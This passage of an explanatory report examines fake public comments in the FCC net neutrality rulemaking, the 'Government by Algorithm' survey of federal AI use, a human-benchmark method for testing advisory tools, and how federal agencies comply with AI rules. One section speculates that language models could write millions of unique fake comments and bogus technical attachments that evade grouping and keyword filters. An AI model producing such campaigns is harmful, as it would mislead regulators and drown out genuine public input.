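For comparison, she used the comments that the FCC cited in its final order. In the *Dataset Card for fcc-comments* on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, she describes using a program to extract 1,886 citations from the order's footnotes. The program caught 98% of the citations in randomly chosen paragraphs, and she matched all but three of the extracted citations to documents. She could then see how much of the relevant information the regulators had cited.

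They had cited much of it, even though fake comments outnumbered the rest three to one. Handan-Nader attributes this to the old habit of gathering information through interest groups. The filing system probably helped too. Almost all the comments came through a simple web form, while most organized groups sent attachments. Fewer than 14,000 submissions had attachments, so officials looking for technical or legal arguments could start with those.

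The result is reassuring, but it shows less than the two randomized studies do, because nobody knows what the FCC would have cited without the fake comments. Officials may also cite a comment to defend a choice they have already made, so a citation doesn't prove that the comment changed anyone's mind.

She is less confident that comments show how many people care. Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?* (2020) reports that about 77% of the comments favoured repealing net neutrality. When researchers removed the likely fakes, about 800,000 were left, and the vast majority supported keeping it. But Handan-Nader's dataset card warns that there is no reliable way to separate mass comments that people agreed to send from those sent in their names without their knowledge, because the text can be identical.

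This also makes the number of fakes uncertain. A three-to-one ratio implies about 18 million, but *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) reports that the New York Attorney General counted 9.3 million comments under false identities. The counts probably differ because they treat form letters sent in real people's names differently. The article still concludes, as she does, that such comments "do not represent a crisis" for regulation.

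### Comments written by language models

Both articles are about a time when most mass comments were copies. Only about 6% of the net neutrality comments were unique, and software can group the rest. Language models can now write millions of unique comments. Bridget Dooling, a scholar of regulation, told Nextgov's *Spamming democracy* (2023) that large numbers of unique, substantive comments could strain agencies' staff, but that agencies are used to checking the merits of what they receive.

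Her finding about information should still partly hold. Officials who start with organizations they know will not be misled by a million strangers, however well the strangers write. But a model can write a long technical attachment from a research group that doesn't exist, which would put fakes in the small pile and make an unknown engineer with real evidence harder to notice. BM25 would not help much, since a model can easily copy the vocabulary of the agency's questions.

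Counting public support would become even harder if a campaign had a language model write a different text for every name. Handan-Nader's dataset labels a comment as mass only if at least ten identical or nearly identical copies exist, so each of these texts sent through the web form would count as an individual's comment.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of her comparison on a rulemaking from 2025 or 2026, so all this is still a prediction. An agency could test it without waiting for an attack by adding machine-written comments to a copy of an old docket and checking whether its staff still find the evidence they cited the first time.

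## What did "Government by Algorithm" recommend, and what has federal policy done since?

Engstrom, Ho, Sharkey and Cuéllar wanted agencies to develop their own technical expertise and proposed checking AI tools against a random sample of cases that people decide without AI. The White House now requires agencies to test and monitor their riskiest AI, but it doesn't require that comparison, and several agencies missed the deadline for the existing rules. The clearest documented link between the report and later policy is a short advisory statement that ACUS adopted in 2020.

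### What the survey counted

In 2019 little was known about which AI tools the federal government had. Between January and August of that year, Engstrom and colleagues searched agency websites, news articles, congressional testimony and other public documents to compile a list. They covered 142 agencies, leaving out military and intelligence bodies and any agency with fewer than 400 employees.

"Government by Algorithm" found 157 uses of AI at 64 agencies, or 45% of those it studied. The 64 include agencies that had planned to use AI but not yet done so, and only a third of the uses were fully deployed. About 7% of the agencies accounted for 70% of the uses.

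Computer scientists on the team rated 12% of the uses as highly sophisticated. That figure probably understates the government's sophistication, because public documents gave too little detail to rate 61% of the uses. Of the uses the team could rate, 31% were highly sophisticated. Agency staff had built 53% of the tools, and commercial contractors had built 33%. The rest came from universities, public competitions and similar collaborations.

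### The seven case studies

The team also interviewed officials for seven case studies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had several tools for detecting possible fraud. One learned the trading patterns of people who had lost money, then flagged people whose profitable trades did not fit those patterns. Customs and Border Protection matched travellers' faces to passport and visa photographs, and was developing software to assess the risk posed by passengers and cargo. The agency relied heavily on contractors, and could not explain the failure rate of an iris scanner because the technology was proprietary.

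The Patent and Trademark Office was testing software to find earlier inventions and similar-looking trademarks. It never deployed one of the search tools, because the tool only helped examiners with a computer science background work faster. The Food and Drug Administration tried to find dangerous drugs by analysing reports of bad reactions. One model caught 91% of the serious outcomes in reports of liver failure and wrongly flagged 4.9% of the others, but officials did not think the results were accurate enough to use. The data were also poorly suited to the question, because nearly everyone in such reports has fallen ill, so they don't show how many people take a drug safely.

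The chapter on public comments describes how the consulting firm Emprata analysed the 2017 net neutrality comments for an industry group. Emprata sorted most comments by hand or by key phrases and used machine learning only for the last 1%. After allowing for suspicious comments, it found that most unique American comments favoured repeal. The later researchers from the previous section found the opposite among the comments they considered genuine, so the result evidently depends on which comments one excludes. The same chapter covers the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which used software to sort complaints by topic. The Postal Service, the last of the seven, tested self-driving trucks between Phoenix and Dallas with drivers still on board.

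Social Security is the closest of these cases to Handan-Nader's work on veterans' appeals. In 2016 the agency received more than 2.5 million disability claims, and nearly 700,000 went to a hearing. Some of its judges granted benefits in over 90% of their cases, and others in under 10%.

Kurt Glaze, a Social Security attorney who had turned to programming, built a tool called Insight that reads draft decisions and raises more than 30 kinds of warning. A simple one catches a citation to a regulation that doesn't exist. A harder one checks whether the claimant's physical capacity, as the draft describes it, fits the official requirements of a job. Those requirements come from a directory that dates from the 1990s, so a warning can be wrong because the job has changed since then. Some warnings follow fixed rules, and others come from classifiers trained on fairly small sets of examples. Glaze's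 team included a warning only if it was more than 80% accurate.

Insight's effects are much less clear. In internal reports, the agency credited it with faster work and fewer returned cases but did not explain how it had measured this. Appeals staff could choose whether to use the tool, and those who did may already have been more careful. When the agency's inspector general surveyed users, 80% found the warnings accurate, but only 30% said that Insight sped up their work. The inspector general recommended that the agency find a way to measure whether the tool was achieving its goals.

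### Expertise and disclosure

The argument for in-house expertise is that writing software for a government task involves legal choices. A programmer who decides when Insight should flag a draft as inconsistent is interpreting disability law, and a contractor may not know that law or see how staff use the tool. People who commit fraud change their methods, so someone has to keep updating the SEC's models. Contractors can also have conflicts of interest. The company that classified patent applications for the government also sold services to applicants.

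The case studies only partly support this argument. Glaze knew which warnings would be useful because he had decided cases himself. But the Patent Office had also built its failed search tool in-house, which suggests that knowing the users' work matters more than working for the agency. Relying on such people also has drawbacks, since they are rare and Insight used simpler methods than the best available. Handan-Nader's chapter on satellite images also warned that agencies lack technical staff.

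On disclosure, Engstrom and colleagues would treat benefits and enforcement differently. A benefits agency might publish its entire model, because wrong decisions are very harmful and claimants have less opportunity to game the system. But an investment adviser who knew which phrases the SEC's model flagged could leave them out of their filings. Large firms with data scientists would be best at this, so enforcement might fall more heavily on small ones. The distinction isn't always clear, since patent applicants also want something from the government but have long adjusted their applications to reach units that grant more patents.

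Even full disclosure may not achieve much, because most judges and claimants could not understand a model's code, and its own engineers may not know why it gave a particular answer. Appeals help the person who appeals, but they are unlikely to reveal a fault that affects thousands of decisions. Engstrom and colleagues discuss giving courts more scope to review these tools and creating an AI oversight board. They also propose the human benchmark, which tests a tool by its results, so no one has to understand how it works.

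### How a human benchmark works

The agency picks some cases at random and has its staff decide them without the tool. It then compares the results with those of cases decided with the tool. Social Security could do this with Insight, and the SEC could investigate some firms without looking at their risk scores.

In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year using a tool that recommends granting or denying each one. For a random 2,000 claims, the agency records the tool's recommendation but hides it from the people deciding them. Experienced reviewers then decide again 500 claims from this group and 500 from the rest, without knowing which group each claim came from. The agency treats the reviewers' answers as correct.

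| Wrong decisions by staff (invented numbers) | Tool off | Tool on |
|---|---|---|
| When the tool's advice was wrong (100 claims in each group) | 20 | 50 |
| When the tool's advice was right (400 claims in each group) | 30 | 25 |
| All 500 claims in each group | 50 (10%) | 75 (15%) |

Staff at this agency are right 90% of the time when they work alone, but only 85% of the time when they use the tool. Without the benchmark of staff working alone, the agency would probably be pleased, because the tool itself is right 80% of the time and staff would seem to be catching its mistakes. The tool's bad advice misleads staff much more than its good advice helps them. This is automation bias, the tendency to defer too readily to a machine. If staff using the tool had done as well as their unaided colleagues on the cases where its advice was bad, their error rate would have been 9%, compared with 10%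 for staff working alone, and the tool would have been slightly useful.

The margin of error on the five-point difference is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 500 + 0.15 × 0.85 / 500) ≈ 0.04

so the tool probably adds between 1 and 9 wrong decisions per 100 claims. Over the 98,000 claims decided with it, that is somewhere between 900 and 8,900 extra mistakes a year. This is enough evidence to pause the tool, though an agency that wanted a more precise figure would have to review more claims.

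A large agency needs to decide and review only a small share of its cases by hand, because precision depends mostly on the size of the sample, not on the total number of cases. Those cases also give it new training examples and a way to check its vendors' promises. The cost of this manual work is a much better reason for a small agency with a few thousand cases a year to decline.

Some people will also object that a lottery could give two claimants with the same disability different answers, but at Social Security the answer can already depend heavily on which judge hears the case. The lottery is fair as long as nobody knows which group is better off. Once the agency does know, it should end the test and reopen the decisions that went wrong. No agency could responsibly turn off certain tools at random, such as a check of airline passengers against a terrorist watchlist. People could instead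 review a random sample afterwards, which would reveal some errors but would not show how staff perform without the tool.

Human decisions can also be wrong or biased, and Engstrom and colleagues note that they are often the source of a model's bias. If an agency treated its staff's unaided decisions as the right answers, it would mark a tool wrong whenever the tool corrected a staff mistake. The example therefore uses separate reviewers. Reviewers also make mistakes, as the veterans' appeals study showed, so an outside check such as court rulings is better where one exists.

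The benchmark works best if it starts when the tool is introduced. Staff who have used a tool for years may have learned from its warnings or forgotten how to work without it, and either would distort the comparison.

### What federal rules require now

In December 2020 ACUS adopted Statement 20, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a nonbinding list of issues for agencies to consider, including bias, technical capacity and oversight. The statement drew on two reports ACUS had commissioned, "Government by Algorithm" and another by the law professor Cary Coglianese.

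The binding requirements came from the White House. A 2020 executive order required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. The 2024 memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. In April 2025 the Trump administration replaced it with another OMB memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), which kept many of the same practices.

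M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, which the National Law Review describes as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights, privacy or safety. Before deployment, an agency must test the system and assess its likely impact. Afterwards, it must monitor the system for harm, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The agency must also train staff, provide fail-safes, allow appeals and let users give feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to do all this or stop using the system, unless they obtained a waiver.

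A human benchmark would be one way to do the monitoring, but the list doesn't include one. An agency could apparently comply by showing that a model is accurate, without finding out whether its staff make better decisions with it.

In another memo, M-26-04, OMB tells agencies to request documents such as model cards and acceptable use policies, according to Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*. Fiddler adds that such documents don't show whether a system still complies after deployment. The company sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in saying this, but the point is sound. On privacy, GAO found that as of January 2026 OMB's guidance did not fully address eight of ten challenges that experts had identified.

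### How far agencies comply

Forty-one agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). This total can't be fairly compared with the 157 uses from 2020, because agencies now report their own uses and the reporting rules have changed. Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact. For more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed, agencies left out some of the required information about managing risk. These omissions don't prove that an agency skipped a test, but the public can't tell whether it did.

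That share has probably fallen since. When the April deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had withdrawn or moved back four others. The Environmental Protection Agency had not yet met all the requirements for its one deployed high-impact use, apparently its tool for choosing which hazardous waste producers to inspect. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had neither posted updated inventories nor replied. Nobody seems to have published a full count since.

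Agencies can also avoid the rules by classifying a tool as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Brookings found 32 uses that had lost their high-risk label between 2024 and 2025, including nine in law enforcement at the Department of Justice. For more than half of these, the agency's reason was that the tool was not the principal basis for a decision. The 2024 rules had also covered AI that "significantly influenced" an outcome.

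In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management similarly advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

The rules are weak here because agencies can currently classify a tool without measuring what staff would do without it. Until an agency measures this, it can't know whether the tool is the principal basis for its decisions. The influence of a tool that only advises depends on how often staff follow it. In the invented example, staff made every final decision, and the tool still raised their error rate by half.

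Agencies don't seem to have followed the advice on in-house expertise either. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed AI uses whose origin is known. Since the start of 2025, the government has advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise.

### Did the report cause any of this?

Statement 20 shows that "Government by Algorithm" influenced ACUS, which had commissioned it. The evidence for wider influence rests mostly on timing. The order creating the inventories came later the same year and called for much the same list that the researchers had compiled, but no public evidence seems to connect the two. OMB bases M-25-21 on two laws and two executive orders. One of those laws, the AI in Government Act, was already before Congress when Engstrom and colleagues were writing, and they mention it in their introduction.

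Handan-Nader's studies have an even weaker documented connection to these rules. Engstrom and colleagues mention academic researchers who use satellite images to find large livestock farms, as an example of where enforcement tools might go next. The researchers aren't named in the text, but the description fits the model that she and Ho had published the year before. The best-documented official use of her work is GAO's citation of the veterans' appeals study.
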